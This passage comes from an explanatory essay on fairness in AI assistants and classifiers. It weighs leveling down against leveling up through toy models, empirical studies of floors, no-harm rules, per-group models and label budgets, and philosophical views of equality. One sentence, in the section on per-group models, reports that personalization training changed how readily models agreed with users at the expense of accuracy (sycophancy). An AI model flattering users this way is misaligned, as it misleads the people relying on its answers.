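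They found a milder version of this in ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. For each of six overlapping groups, they divided the group's welfare under its best fixed mixture of coffees by its welfare under the policy being tested. A ratio of 1 means the policy matched that mixture, and higher ratios mean it did worse. Learning one mixture for everybody raised average welfare compared with serving the coffees at random, but lowered it for several groups. The worst-served group's ratio averaged 1.28 under the single mixture, compared with 1.12 under random serving. A policy that took people's groups into account reduced it to 1.08.

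Dividing users or domains into finer groups reveals more, but each group is harder to measure. If 50 groups all have a true quality of 0.60 and each is tested on 100 questions, the lowest score will typically be about 0.49 by chance alone. With two groups, it would be about 0.57. A developer who trusts the score of 0.49 will direct training to a group that needs no special help. For the method Brodkey and colleagues propose, adding groups requires few extra comparisons, but halving the size of the smallest group roughly doubles the number needed.

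An algorithm that infers the groups from people's choices may still fail to identify the worst-served one. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues showed that choices between two answers are sometimes not enough to distinguish populations with different preferences, and that richer feedback, such as comparisons among three answers, may be necessary. Without such feedback, quite different ways of dividing the users may fit the data equally well, and each may have a different worst-served group.

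## How can weak groups be raised without lowering strong ones?

A developer can raise a weak group without lowering a strong one by adding something the strong group doesn't have to give up, such as new data, spare capacity or a separate model. Rules about outcomes add nothing of that kind, but they can keep a developer from narrowing the gap in a harmful way. Here is how the five models from the first section fare under two such rules:

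| Model | Quality for A | Quality for B | Floor of 0.50 for each group | No group worse off than under M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Fails | Passes |
| M1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Fails | Fails |
| M2 | 0.70 | 0.55 | Passes | Fails |
| M3 | 0.80 | 0.55 | Passes | Passes |
| M4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Fails | Fails |

Only M3 meets both the floor and the no-harm rule. If M3 isn't available, following the floor means choosing M2, which lowers A by 0.10, while following the no-harm rule means going back to M0, which leaves B at 0.40. M4 has the smallest gap but fails both tests.

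### A floor for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose floors, which they call *minimum-rate constraints*, as a replacement for parity. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, write the rule as minimizing the average loss subject to

H_g ≤ h for every group g,

where H_g is the group's rate of some harm, such as missed cancers, and h is the highest acceptable rate. Making the better-served group worse can't help to satisfy this condition. But the condition alone would still allow it, since A could fall from 0.80 to 0.50 without breaking the rule. Minimizing the average loss is what makes the developer choose M3 over M2, and it ensures that the best permitted model is Pareto efficient.

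Mittelstadt and colleagues tried this on census data with a classifier that gave men a higher rate of positive decisions than women. As they tightened a parity constraint, the men's rate fell. When they instead raised a minimum rate for both groups, the women's rate climbed until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. Narrowing the gap to a given size this way typically lowers overall accuracy more than parity does. A lower minimum, which raised the women's rate only as far as parity had and left the men's unchanged, preserved more accuracy than parity did. These results come from the training data and rely on a separate decision threshold for each group.

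An assistant has no such thresholds for most of what it does, so developers have to enforce a floor by adjusting the weight each group gets in training. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* derives these weights for a simplified case in which each person's welfare is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answers. In that case, the best model that meets a set of floors also maximizes a weighted average of everyone's welfare, with extra weight only for people who would otherwise fall below their floors.

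In the earlier model with a single adjustable weight w, ordinary training gave A a quality of 0.80 and B 0.40. A floor of 0.50 raises B's share of the training weight from 20 to about 34 percent and lowers A's quality to 0.76. A floor of 0.60 lowers A's quality to 0.69, so raising B from 0.50 to 0.60 reduces A's quality by nearly twice as much as raising B from 0.40 to 0.50. Above 0.64, the minimax value, no setting of w meets the floor for both groups. The same paper proves that, in its setting, each further rise in a floor lowers average welfare by at least as much as the previous rise of the same size.

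It also tests floors using the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model answers. Under both RLHF and plain maximization of average welfare, some of them did worse than if the model had picked between the two answers at random. Floors protected these people, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose. Most of that drop was due to a few people whose floors were hard to meet.

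A common floor requires a common scale of quality, which preference data don't provide. The paper describes two floors that avoid this problem by comparing each person only with themselves. One requires that nobody do worse than under random choice, and the other that nobody lose more than a set fraction of the most they could have gained. Random choice is a low bar for an assistant. How high a floor should be is a moral question, and *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) lists a guaranteed minimum as a separate standard of justice, alongside equality and maximin.

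Instead of setting a floor for B, a developer can set how much A may lose for a given gain to B. Ramesh and colleagues propose a mix of average and worst-group loss in which χ, the weight on the worst-group loss, sets this trade-off. In the single-weight example, a χ of about 0.17 produces the same model as a floor of 0.50. The two methods give different results when the developer is wrong about what B can achieve. In the earlier case where mistakes in B's test answers keep its measured quality at 0.30 or below, a developer who keeps adding weight to reach the floor of 0.50 will push A down to 0.32 without reaching the floor. With χ at 0.17, A stays at 0.76. But the mix guarantees B no particular quality and doesn't protect A from loss, since any χ above zero lowers A in this example.

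### No-harm rules

A no-harm rule requires that

new loss for group g ≤ original loss for group g, for every group g.

The developer can always satisfy the rule by keeping the original model, but the rule doesn't guarantee any improvement for the weak group. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, build a method around this fallback. They train an image model to represent each group's pictures separately and add a classifier for each group. For each group, they then use either its own classifier or an ordinary model trained on everyone, whichever did better for that group on validation data.

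On photographs of skin lesions, with patients grouped by age, the area under the ROC curve rose from 75.1% to 76.0% for the worst-served group and stayed at 88.2% for the best-served group. Group DRO lowered the worst-served group's score to 74.5%. The largest gain for a worst-served group across the ten comparisons was 3.0 points, on a set of faces.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the validation data. In one of three runs on eye scans, the method chose a classifier that scored 83.66 for the better-served group on new data, compared with 83.80 for the ordinary model. Tan, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may fail if new data differ much from the validation data. Chance can also make a harmless update look harmful. If retraining has no real effect on ten languages, and the developer tests each one on fresh questions, the probability that all ten score at least as well as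 before is about one in 1,000. A strict no-harm rule would therefore reject nearly every such update. Some tolerance is necessary, but if each release may lower a group's score by 0.01 compared with the previous one, ten releases could lower it by 0.10. Comparing every release with the same fixed baseline prevents this.

Combining a no-harm rule with a target for the gap can still keep the strong group from improving. The researchers also tried choosing classifiers to minimize the gap, provided that neither group did worse than under the ordinary model. In another run on the eye scans, the available new classifiers scored 82.17 for one group and 83.13 for the other. The procedure gave the first group its new classifier but kept the second on the ordinary model, at 82.02, because this cut the gap from 0.96 to 0.15 points. The second group did no worse than before, but it missed an improvement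 that would not have harmed the first group.

A developer with one shared model can't return individual groups to the previous model, so it has to accept or reject the new one for everyone. Training methods can make rejection less likely, as AIR does by removing one source of pressure on its anchors, but the developer still needs to run the check.

### A model for each group

*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) describes training a separate classifier on each group. The developer trains several candidates per group, which differ in how many people they approve, and picks the combination with the lowest joint loss. Fitting one group then doesn't change the parameters used for another. But the joint loss can include a parity requirement, and separate classifiers can then make the best-served group worse off, just as a shared one can.

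Separate classifiers also lose the benefit of other groups' data. Tan, Wang and colleagues trained such classifiers on top of a shared image network. When the eye scans came from three racial groups of equal size, this raised the worst-served group's score from 78.1 to 80.4, more than their own method did. On the skin photographs, where the age groups differed in size, it lowered the worst-served group's score from 75.1 to 73.7. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) extends the approach to cases where the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group. Its method learns how to divide the population and trains a classifier for each part, so that each part's own classifier is the most accurate one for it.

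For a language model, a separate version can be a small set of extra weights added to the shared ones. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* found that such versions improved results for every group but widened the gaps between groups. It also tested how specific the improvement was to each group, using survey questions on which the groups' most common answers differ. The original models chose a given group's answer 29.1 percent of the time. That group's own version, trained with DPO, chose it 40.6 percent of the time, while another group's version chose it only 28.0 percent of the time. A person assigned to the wrong group would therefore get slightly worse results than with no personalization. Naming the group in the prompt, without any training, raised the rate only to 30.2 percent.

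A model can match a group's opinions and still serve it poorly. The training also changed how readily the models agreed with users at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy), and the changes differed from group to group. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that training on pooled preferences should be only a temporary solution, but accepts that personalized systems could manipulate people. It calls for systems that outsiders can audit, that users can challenge and that still uphold universal standards.

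Personalization works best when users' preferences conflict. If one user wants long answers and another wants short ones, two versions of the model can satisfy both. But if a user gets poor answers because the model has seen little Yorùbá text, a separate version would have no more Yorùbá to learn from.

### Where to spend the next labels

Collecting more data for the weak group takes nothing from the strong group unless the budget is fixed. With a fixed budget, the developer has to decide whose preferences to ask about next. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision using *personas*, which are written profiles of users. For each persona and prompt, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, predicts which of two answers the persona prefers. The developer has the budget to replace a fifth of these predictions with true labels.

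They define a persona's utility U as 1 minus the average squared error of its labels, counting true labels as free of error. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), buys one label at a time, always choosing the one with the largest estimated gain in welfare. That gain is roughly proportional to

s · w · (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

Here s is the error the label would remove, which the method estimates by having three stronger models predict the same preference. The weight w is the priority the developer gives that persona. The last factor favors personas whose labels are currently poor, provided ρ is below 1. With ρ = −5, removing the same amount of error counts about 1.6 times as much for a persona at 0.77 as for one at 0.87. The researchers prove that buying labels one by one this way yields the best possible set if the estimates are right.

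The table shows average utility, in percent, for their African personas. The target group is a random tenth of the personas, representing users a developer might want to favor.

| Labels | All personas | Worst-served tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 81.87 | 77.05 | 80.96 |
| One fifth true, chosen at random | 85.53 | 81.81 | 84.87 |
| WAPA, equal priority, ρ = 1 | 90.38 | 87.53 | 90.39 |
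| WAPA, double priority for target, ρ = −5 | 90.24 | 87.11 | 94.43 |

Favoring a target group when buying labels can't make anybody's labels worse than buying none would, because a true label only removes error. But it can leave some people with worse labels than they would get if the same budget were spent another way. Favoring the target group raised that group by 4.0 points and lowered the worst-served tenth by 0.4. The setting of ρ kept that loss small. With double priority and ρ = 1, more than a third of the budget went to the target group. Changing ρ from 1 to −5 then raised the worst-served tenth by 1.2 to 1.5 points across the four main sets of personas, while the target group lost some of its gain.

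The researchers next trained the small model with DPO on the mixture of true and predicted labels. With double priority for the target group and ρ = −5, WAPA achieved 75 to 86 percent of the average improvement that true labels for every comparison would have brought, compared with 50 to 59 percent for a competing method, BAL-PM. In absolute terms, WAPA's lead was small, at 0.3 to 0.5 points on average and 0.7 to 1.3 points for the worst-served tenth. Changing the priorities had even less effect. In the two regions where the researchers tried this, no measure of the trained model's utility for its training personas moved by more than 0.13 points.

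Thirteen people also ranked the trained models' written answers by how well they suited a persona. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, where 1 is best, compared with 2.31 for the model trained entirely on true labels and 2.75 for random selection. But the fully labeled model came first in 38 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for WAPA. The training preferences were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would choose among real people. The main results also don't separate the best-served personas from the rest, and those personas could still have lost quality when the model trained on everyone's labels together.

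### When one group's gain must come from another

Sometimes no design can help the weak group without hurting the strong one. In the single-weight model, which has no spare capacity, raising w from its starting value helps B and hurts A, and lowering it does the reverse, so a no-harm rule permits only the starting value. The same trade-off arises with a fixed budget that the developer is already spending efficiently, and with a fixed number of places.

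Goethals and colleagues prove what a developer should expect when the number of places is fixed, such as follow-up appointments for patients a classifier flags. They assume that giving a group more places always reduces the harm to that group.

1. To make the worst-off group's harm as small as possible, the developer must use every place. Otherwise the worst-off group could have the spare ones.
2. If some group suffers less harm than the worst-off group, moving places from the former to the latter reduces the largest harm.
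3. The developer can keep doing this until every group suffers the same harm.

Leveling up as far as possible therefore makes the groups equal, but the worse-served group's gain comes from the better-served group's loss. Leaving places empty to equalize the groups would still be leveling down.

In the earlier cancer screening example, the same loss can be avoidable in one clinic and unavoidable in another. Each flagged patient needs one appointment.

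| Option | Recall for A | Recall for B | Appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.50 | 94% | 54% | 180 |
| Raise B and lower A | 72% | 72% | 180 |
| Raise B partway, leave A alone | 94% | 72% | 220 |
| Lower A only | 54% | 54% | 120 |

A clinic with 220 appointments can raise B to 72 percent without missing any more cancers in A. A clinic with 180 can't, and the best it can do for the worse-off group is 72 percent in both. Lowering A alone wastes 60 appointments even in the smaller clinic.

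Goethals and colleagues also measured how much precision (the share of selected people who were correctly selected) falls when groups are equalized and the number of places stays the same. Averaged over every possible number of places, equalizing recall lowered precision by at most 0.014 on six datasets, and equalizing selection rates lowered it by up to 0.069. The loss at a particular number of places could be negligible or very large, so a developer should measure it at the number that applies.

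Adding places can equalize selection rates without taking a place from anyone. If 10 percent of people get a place and the disadvantaged group makes up 20 percent of the population, this requires extra places for at most 2.5 percent of the population.

Users mostly don't compete for an assistant's answers as they do for appointments, because a correct answer in English doesn't prevent a correct answer in Hindi. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise count accuracy in cancer screening among the goods that people don't have to compete for. Groups of users do compete for the labels, computing time and model capacity that go into the assistant. A developer can buy more of each, so a loss that is unavoidable in one model may be avoidable in a larger one.

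### Testing whether a loss was avoidable

Suppose a developer has built M2, in which A lost 0.10 and B gained 0.15, and wants to know whether A's loss was necessary. A useful first step is to train a model for B alone, starting from the same pretrained model.

If that model's quality for B is also about 0.40, competition with A probably isn't holding B back. B needs better data, or its test contains errors, so lowering A's quality is unlikely to help. This result is less conclusive for a small group, because a model trained only on that group's data may do badly simply because it can't learn from other groups' data.

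If the model reaches 0.55, the developer can give it to B and keep M0 for A, so each group gets the same quality as under M3. In that case, any developer who can run two models and tell which group each user belongs to could have avoided A's loss in M2.

A good model for B alone doesn't prove that one model can serve both groups. In the single-weight example, B could reach 0.72 alone, yet every shared setting that helps B hurts A. A developer who must release a single model can train versions with different group weights, data mixtures and model sizes, preferably several times each to allow for chance, and look for one that is better than M2 for at least one group and worse for none. Finding such a version proves that some of the harm in M2 was avoidable. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the harm was unavoidable, because a version the developer didn't try might still work.

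The search has to compare the groups' scores directly, because comparing versions only by average quality and gap size would never rule out M4.

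## Is anything gained when equality benefits no one?

Suppose the developer finds nothing like M3 and must choose between M0 and M1. Moving to M1 lowers quality for group A by 0.20 without raising it for group B, so no user has a reason to want it. But anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to count M1's smaller gap in its favor. Many philosophers find this absurd and conclude that equality has no value of its own. Others accept this implication, or try to describe the value of equality so that the smaller gap doesn't count in M1's favor.

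### The leveling-down objection

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1991) distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. *Telic* egalitarians believe it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others, so a more equal outcome is always better in one way. *Deontic* egalitarians don't think unequal outcomes are bad in themselves, but they think people should sometimes aim for equality for another moral reason, such as a duty to treat others fairly.

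The leveling-down objection applies to the telic view. If inequality is bad, removing it must be an improvement in one way, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would remove the inequality between the sighted and the blind. Telic egalitarians can agree that this would be monstrous, because most of them value people's welfare as well as equality. But they have to say that something about the result would be good, and Parfit reports that many people find this impossible to believe. Likewise, the objection in the case of M1 is that telic egalitarians see anything good in it, even if they wouldn't choose it.

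The objection applies only if B gains nothing. If users from both groups apply for the same jobs and have the assistant write their applications, lowering the quality of A's applications may get some of B's users hired. Those users would be better off even though the assistant's answers to them had not improved, so M1 would be a trade-off in welfare. Inequality can also cause envy or put some people in the power of others. Nobody in this debate denies that equality can be useful in these ways.

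An assistant's quality is also only a small part of how well off someone is. If A's users are poorer or sicker than B's, M1 takes from people who were already worse off, so a telic egalitarian has a reason to oppose it.

Parfit sets such effects aside by imagining a world whose two halves don't know of each other. In one version, half the people are at 100 and half at 200, and in the other, everyone is at 140. Anyone who prefers the second version because it is more equal must think inequality is bad in itself, since here it can't cause envy or domination. One could also prefer the second version on the priority view, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but on that view M1 has nothing in its favor. Hindi and English speakers who use the same assistant are in a similar position to Parfit's two halves if neither group knows what answers the other gets.

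Parfit thinks the telic view most naturally covers everyone who ever lives, including Stone Age hunter-gatherers. On that reading, it would be bad that people who used assistants in 2023 got worse answers than people get now, and it would be in one way good if today's assistants got worse.

### Can a change be better if it is better for nobody?

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, traces the objection to a premise that he calls the Slogan. With the premise written out, the argument is valid:

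1. M1 is not better than M0 for anyone in any respect.
2. One situation can't be better than another in any respect unless it is better for someone in some respect.
3. M1 is therefore not better than M0 in any respect.

The second step is the Slogan. Temkin rejects it with an example about the afterlife. In one version, saints fare well and sinners fare badly. In another, the saints fare just as well, but the sinners fare even better. The second version is worse for no one, so the Slogan implies that it isn't worse in any way. Most people would say that it is worse in at least one respect, because mass murderers shouldn't fare better than saints.

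The philosopher John Broome replies that the second version is bad for someone, because the saints suffer an injustice. Temkin answers that the saints may know nothing about the sinners, or may be glad for them. He then removes the saints from the example and argues that if a world where only sinners exist and all enjoy a saint's reward is unjust, the injustice isn't bad for the sinners. Broome accepts this but denies that such a world is unjust, because he thinks desert concerns only how people should fare relative to one another.

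Broome's first reply also weakens the objection to equality. If an injustice can be bad for saints who never notice it, an egalitarian can say that inequality is bad for B's users even when it has no effect on them. M1 would then be better for someone. Parfit rejects that claim about inequality, but to refute it he needs an argument about what is good for people, and the Slogan doesn't supply one.

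Temkin thinks it's unfair, and therefore bad, for people to be worse off through no fault of their own. Nobody is at fault for having grown up speaking Hindi, so M1 contains less unfairness than M0, and he accepts that this makes M1 better in one respect. He wouldn't choose M1, though: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some."

Rejecting the Slogan doesn't defeat the objection, because a person can agree that the murderers' happiness is bad and still see nothing good in M1. Temkin thinks that without the Slogan, little remains except an insistent denial that equality has value when it is good for no one. Parfit found the Slogan less convincing than the objection it is supposed to support, so refuting it wouldn't have changed his mind much. He thought the objection had great force but wasn't decisive, which seems right. Temkin has shown that the objection doesn't follow from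 an obvious truth about value, but people who find it compelling in the case of blindness don't need to derive it from anything.

### How much weight can equality have?

A pluralist values both equality and welfare, and can rank M1 below M0 overall. Parfit calls pluralists *moderate* if they think a loss of equality never outweighs the benefits when some people gain and nobody loses. *Strong* egalitarians think it sometimes does.

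The moderate view might seem to make equality trivial, a mere tie-breaker. A simple formula shows why it doesn't. Suppose a pluralist scores an outcome for two equally large groups by

average quality − w · gap,

where w is the weight on equality. This is equivalent to the standard-deviation penalty with c = 2w, so leveling down always makes the score worse if w is below 0.5. Parfit's point is that gains in welfare and losses of equality "roughly march in step" in such cases, so one moderate weight can cover them all.

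With w = 0.3, M0 scores 0.48 and M1 scores 0.44. The same weight can still favor equality. In one of Parfit's examples, everyone could be at 100, or half could be at 70 and half at 200. The second outcome has an average 35 points higher, but it scores 96 and the first scores 100, so the pluralist chooses equality. At w = 0.5, the score equals the worse-served group's quality, so a moderate can give equality weight up to the point where only that group counts.

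An objective that uses the variance penalty with λ = 5 ranks M1 above M0, so a developer who uses it is a strong egalitarian in this sense, perhaps without knowing it.

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, finds that moderates must give inequality much less weight if they measure it by adding it up across people. Temkin favors one such measure, the sum of the undeserved differences between every pair of people, because he thinks more of a bad thing is worse than less of it. Suppose A and B each have a million users. M1 lowers quality by 0.20 for each of A's users, which also removes a difference of 0.20 from each of a trillion pairs. M0 is therefore better only if a unit of difference within one pair counts for less than a millionth of a unit of quality for one person. This limit falls as B grows, so in a large enough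 population moderates must give a difference within one pair almost no weight.

Averaging the differences over all pairs avoids this, because the average doesn't grow with the population. But a pluralist who averages gives up Temkin's reason for adding the differences up. Gustafsson notes that capping how much inequality can count doesn't help, since the cap would have to leave inequality with almost no weight in large populations. A developer who compares average quality between groups already avoids the problem.

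Some moderates say that a moral theory should be judged only by its overall verdicts, and their theory never favors M1. Parfit (2012) rejects this defense because a theory can reach the right verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

The disagreement also affects how much a developer would pay for an improvement. Suppose the developer has M1 and could raise A's quality from 0.60 to 0.80 without affecting B. Someone who cares only about average quality counts this as a gain of 0.10. With w = 0.3, the pluralist subtracts 0.06 for the wider gap and counts a gain of 0.04. Both would accept the improvement if it were free, but the pluralist would pay less than half as much for it.

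### Unfair treatment instead of unequal outcomes

Deontic egalitarians needn't see anything good in M1. Parfit imagines someone who is about to hand out resources equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. If the only reason for equal shares was to avoid favoritism, there is nothing to correct, because favoritism didn't cause the unequal shares.

The gap between English and Hindi is partly outside the developer's control, since people have written much more English on the web, and partly the developer's doing. A developer who tests every release in English and never in Hindi gives Hindi speakers grounds for complaint, even if the web would have produced some gap anyway. M1 doesn't address this complaint, because the developer would still have neglected Hindi and would now have made English worse too.

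That response works if the developer's duty is to help the people it neglected. Parfit suggests such a view, on which the worse off have a claim to be raised to the others' level but no claim that the others be brought down. A deontic egalitarian could instead care about whether people receive the same treatment. Parfit points out that if everyone suffers equally unjust treatment, no comparative injustice remains. Someone who objects to comparative injustice for its own sake would therefore count one fewer wrong if the developer neglected English as well. The leveling-down objection then applies to this view's claim about treatment.

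The philosopher Sune Holm interprets parity constraints on classifiers as deontic egalitarianism. Critics complain that parity can require a developer to choose an algorithm that makes some groups worse off and none better off, which Holm identifies as a form of the leveling-down objection. On his interpretation, someone can defend equal error rates by saying that a decision-maker owes the groups equal treatment, without having to say that a leveled-down outcome is better in any way.

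This changes the justification for a parity constraint but not which models it permits. A constraint that allows a gap of up to 0.20 excludes M0 and admits M1, whatever the reason for imposing it. A defender of parity therefore has to explain whom the developer wrongs by keeping M0. B's users are the obvious candidates, but they get the same answers from M0 as from M1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the literature includes both comparative and non-comparative complaints. B's users could make the comparative complaint that their answers are worse than other users' answers, or the non-comparative complaint that their answers are often wrong. M1 partly meets the first complaint but does nothing about the second, which surely matters more for a person who needs medical advice in Hindi.

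Parity may not even ensure that individuals are treated fairly. Holm argued that it applies Broome's principle that fairness requires equal chances of a good. Castro and Loi reply in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that the principle concerns each individual's actual chances, such as the chance of an accurate prediction, whereas parity equalizes only group rates. Suppose every Hindi speaker has a 60 percent chance of a correct answer, while half the English speakers have a 90 percent chance and half have a 30 percent chance. Both groups average 60 percent, so parity holds, even though half the English speakers are only a third as likely as the other half to get a correct answer.

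### Equality that must benefit someone

*Conditional* egalitarians, such as Andrew Mason, hold that equality has value only when it benefits somebody. M1 benefits no one, so its smaller gap has no value, and the objection does not apply to their view. In M2, B gains 0.15, so both that gain and the smaller gap count in M2's favor.

The condition can make tiny benefits matter a great deal. If M1 raised B's quality from 0.40 to 0.401, it would satisfy the condition, and nearly all the reduction in the gap would suddenly count. The condition can also lead to circular rankings. Suppose a conditional egalitarian scores models by average quality minus the gap, ignoring the gap when the more equal model benefits no one. The developer has three models:

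| Model | Quality for A | Quality for B | Average minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| P | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.375 |

P beats M0 because it is better for B and has the better score. Q beats P because it is better for A and has the better score. But M0 beats Q, because Q is worse for A and no better for B, so its equality doesn't count. Whichever model the developer picks, another one beats it. This couldn't happen if the gap had a weight below 0.5. But with such a weight, leveling down never wins overall, so the condition would change only what the egalitarian says about M1, not which model they choose.

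Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen build concern for welfare into equality itself. On their *common good* conception, which they contrast with a purely structural one, equality favors states in which everyone is better off over states in which everyone is worse off. This rules out the result that Zietlow and colleagues found with fair image classifiers, where every group lost accuracy. M1 is a harder case because B loses nothing, so to rule it out, the principle must also count a loss to some people when nobody gains. A critic may object that this only adds a concern for welfare and calls the combination equality. The reply is that equality was always about sharing something worth having, so a reason to share it equally is also a reason not to destroy it.

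Health economists have long used a practical version of this idea. *The ideal of equal health revisited* quotes Culyer and Wagstaff's definition of an equitable distribution of health care as one that produces equal health. They add that greater equality must not come from "reducing the health of some as a deliberate act of policy." Taken literally, this condition excludes both M1 and M2, because A loses in both, so it is stricter than the leveling-down objection requires. It also covers only deliberate harm. A developer who adds a variance penalty may not intend to make A worse off, but releasing M1 after seeing each group's scores is a deliberate act.

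### Standing as equals

*Relational* egalitarians such as Elizabeth Anderson care less about what people have than about how they relate to one another, and want a society without hierarchies of superior and inferior people. Kong (2025) argues in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* that research on fair machine learning has concentrated on distribution and so can't explain what is wrong with stereotypes, or with systems that treat some people as if they didn't exist. Following Anderson and Iris Marion Young, Kong focuses on inequality that is systematic, durable and built into institutions. For example, a single act of discrimination against someone with green eyes is unfair but doesn't create a hierarchy.

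The relational view can explain why some gaps in an assistant's quality matter more than others of the same size. If an assistant repeatedly fails to understand speakers of African American Vernacular English, it may reinforce the view that their speech is inferior, which many of them already face at school and at work. A gap between two groups with no such history doesn't have this effect, although the worse-served users still get bad answers.

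It can also provide an argument for M1. If part of the harm to B's users is the insult of being singled out, that insult may ease when other people get poor service too. B's users would then gain status, even though their answers are no better. Because someone would benefit, the leveling-down objection wouldn't apply. But whether they gain status depends on what the change conveys.

The city of Jackson, Mississippi, had five public swimming pools, four for white people and one for Black people. After courts ruled against segregation, the city closed the pools instead of desegregating them. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that this didn't deny Black residents equal protection of the law, because the pools were closed to people of every race. The closures produced equality in distributive terms, but in relational terms they showed Black residents that the city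 preferred no pools to shared ones.

Mittelstadt and colleagues make a similar argument about fair classifiers. They warn that leveling down can cause stigma, weaken solidarity and show unequal concern for people, as well as making their outcomes worse. They prefer *substantive* equality, which aims to improve the position of disadvantaged people, to *formal* equality, which requires only identical treatment. They object that fairness research adopts strict egalitarianism by default. Researchers choose a parity measure because it is standard, and in doing so settle a moral question they may never have considered.

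They don't conclude that leveling down is always wrong. Someone who wants to justify it has to show who gets worse results, by how much, and what the loss achieves. They find that fairness research doesn't do the measurement, reporting or analysis needed to show this. For M1, a developer would need evidence that B's users benefit in a way their quality scores don't measure, such as having better chances in a competition with A's users.

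The moral argument is stronger than the legal one, because courts have sometimes permitted leveling down, as in Jackson, even though the aims of equality law may favor leveling up. European law gives leveling up more support. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian law that gave a paid Good Friday holiday only to members of certain churches. The court held that, until Austria corrected the law, employers had to give other workers the same benefit if they asked for it. The ruling left Austria free to level down afterward, and it did so by abolishing the special holiday.

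### What group averages have to do with justice

*Telic* and *deontic* views are usually about individuals, whereas fairness measures compare groups. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, therefore argue that group measures test how a system's departures from a just distribution affect different groups, not whether the system satisfies egalitarianism or any other theory of distributive justice.

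One of their examples compares two ways of assigning hourly wages of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros to six people, three in each group. If the wages alternate between the groups, the group averages are 30 and 40 euros. If one group gets the three lowest wages, the averages are 20 and 50. Inequality between individuals is the same in both cases, but the second looks like a bias against a group. Reassigning the same six wages can reduce that bias without lowering total pay.

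The case for spreading a fixed amount of disadvantage more evenly doesn't support M1, because B doesn't gain the quality that A loses. Hertweck and colleagues themselves say it seems unreasonable to impose a fairness rule that may worsen the prospects of every group involved.

They propose measuring both how closely a system meets the chosen theory of justice for individuals and how evenly its failures fall across groups. The result for M1 depends on the theory. Suppose everyone within a group gets the same quality. If the theory is egalitarian, M1 does better than M0 on both measures, so the leveling-down problem remains. If it says everyone should get at least 0.50, the models tie on both measures, because all of A's users and none of B's reach that level under either model.

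With a minimum of 0.70, the two measures rank the models differently. Under M0, half the users reach the minimum, all of them in A. Under M1 nobody does, so the groups fail at the same rate. Hertweck and colleagues regard how to balance the two measures as a moral question. One option they mention is to treat group fairness as a constraint and then choose the model that best fits the theory. Here, that would require the developer to choose M1, although it leaves every user below the minimum.

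### Domains have no welfare

A domain such as mathematics can't be worse off than another domain, so the telic principle that it's bad for some people to be worse off than others doesn't apply to domains. Neither does a duty to treat people fairly. Equal quality across domains can matter only through its effects on people or as evidence about the assistant.

Suppose A is now mathematics and B is law. How a quality gap between them affects a user depends on what that user asks. The table shows the average quality two users get, based on the share of their questions that are about mathematics.

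| Share of questions about mathematics | M0, first user | M0, second user | M1, first user | M1, second user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the users were already equal, so M1 makes both worse off without making them more equal. Even a strong telic egalitarian has no reason to choose it. In the second row, M1 halves the gap between the users by making both worse off. Leveling down domains amounts to leveling down groups only in the last row, where each user asks about a single domain. Since most people ask an assistant about several subjects, equalizing domains will usually be harder to justify than equalizing groups.

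The relational view gives little reason to equalize most domains either. Kong discusses a car insurer whose model wrongly predicts that drivers of red cars have more expensive accidents. Correcting the error would save money, but Kong doesn't consider it a central moral issue, because it has nothing to do with a social hierarchy. A gap in quality between an assistant's chemistry and its poetry is similar. A domain like a minority's history is different, because an assistant that gets it wrong can misrepresent people who never use the assistant. But making its answers about other groups' history worse wouldn't correct its answers about the minority's.

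Uneven quality can also mislead users. Someone who finds that an assistant's mathematics is usually right may trust its legal advice, which under M0 is wrong more than half the time. M1's less reliable mathematics might lead this person to check the legal advice too, which would be a benefit. But a clear warning on legal answers could have the same effect without making the mathematics worse.

Equal scores can also be evidence that a model isn't relying on shortcuts, as Krueger and colleagues argue. The evidence is good only if the equality results from how the model solves problems. A developer could produce the same equal scores by adding random mistakes to the mathematics answers until they were as unreliable as the legal ones, but those scores wouldn't be evidence of how well the model would answer new questions in either domain.

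## How much may the best-served lose so that the worst-served gain?

Compared with M0, M2 raises group B's quality from 0.40 to 0.55 and lowers group A's from 0.80 to 0.70. M4 raises B's only to 0.45 and lowers A's to 0.50. Whether either model is better than M0 depends on how much B's gain counts against A's loss, and philosophers have defended four main answers. To compare them, we assume for now that the groups are the same size, that everyone in a group gets the same quality, and that quality measures how well off the assistant makes its users.

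### Four ways to weigh a loss against a gain

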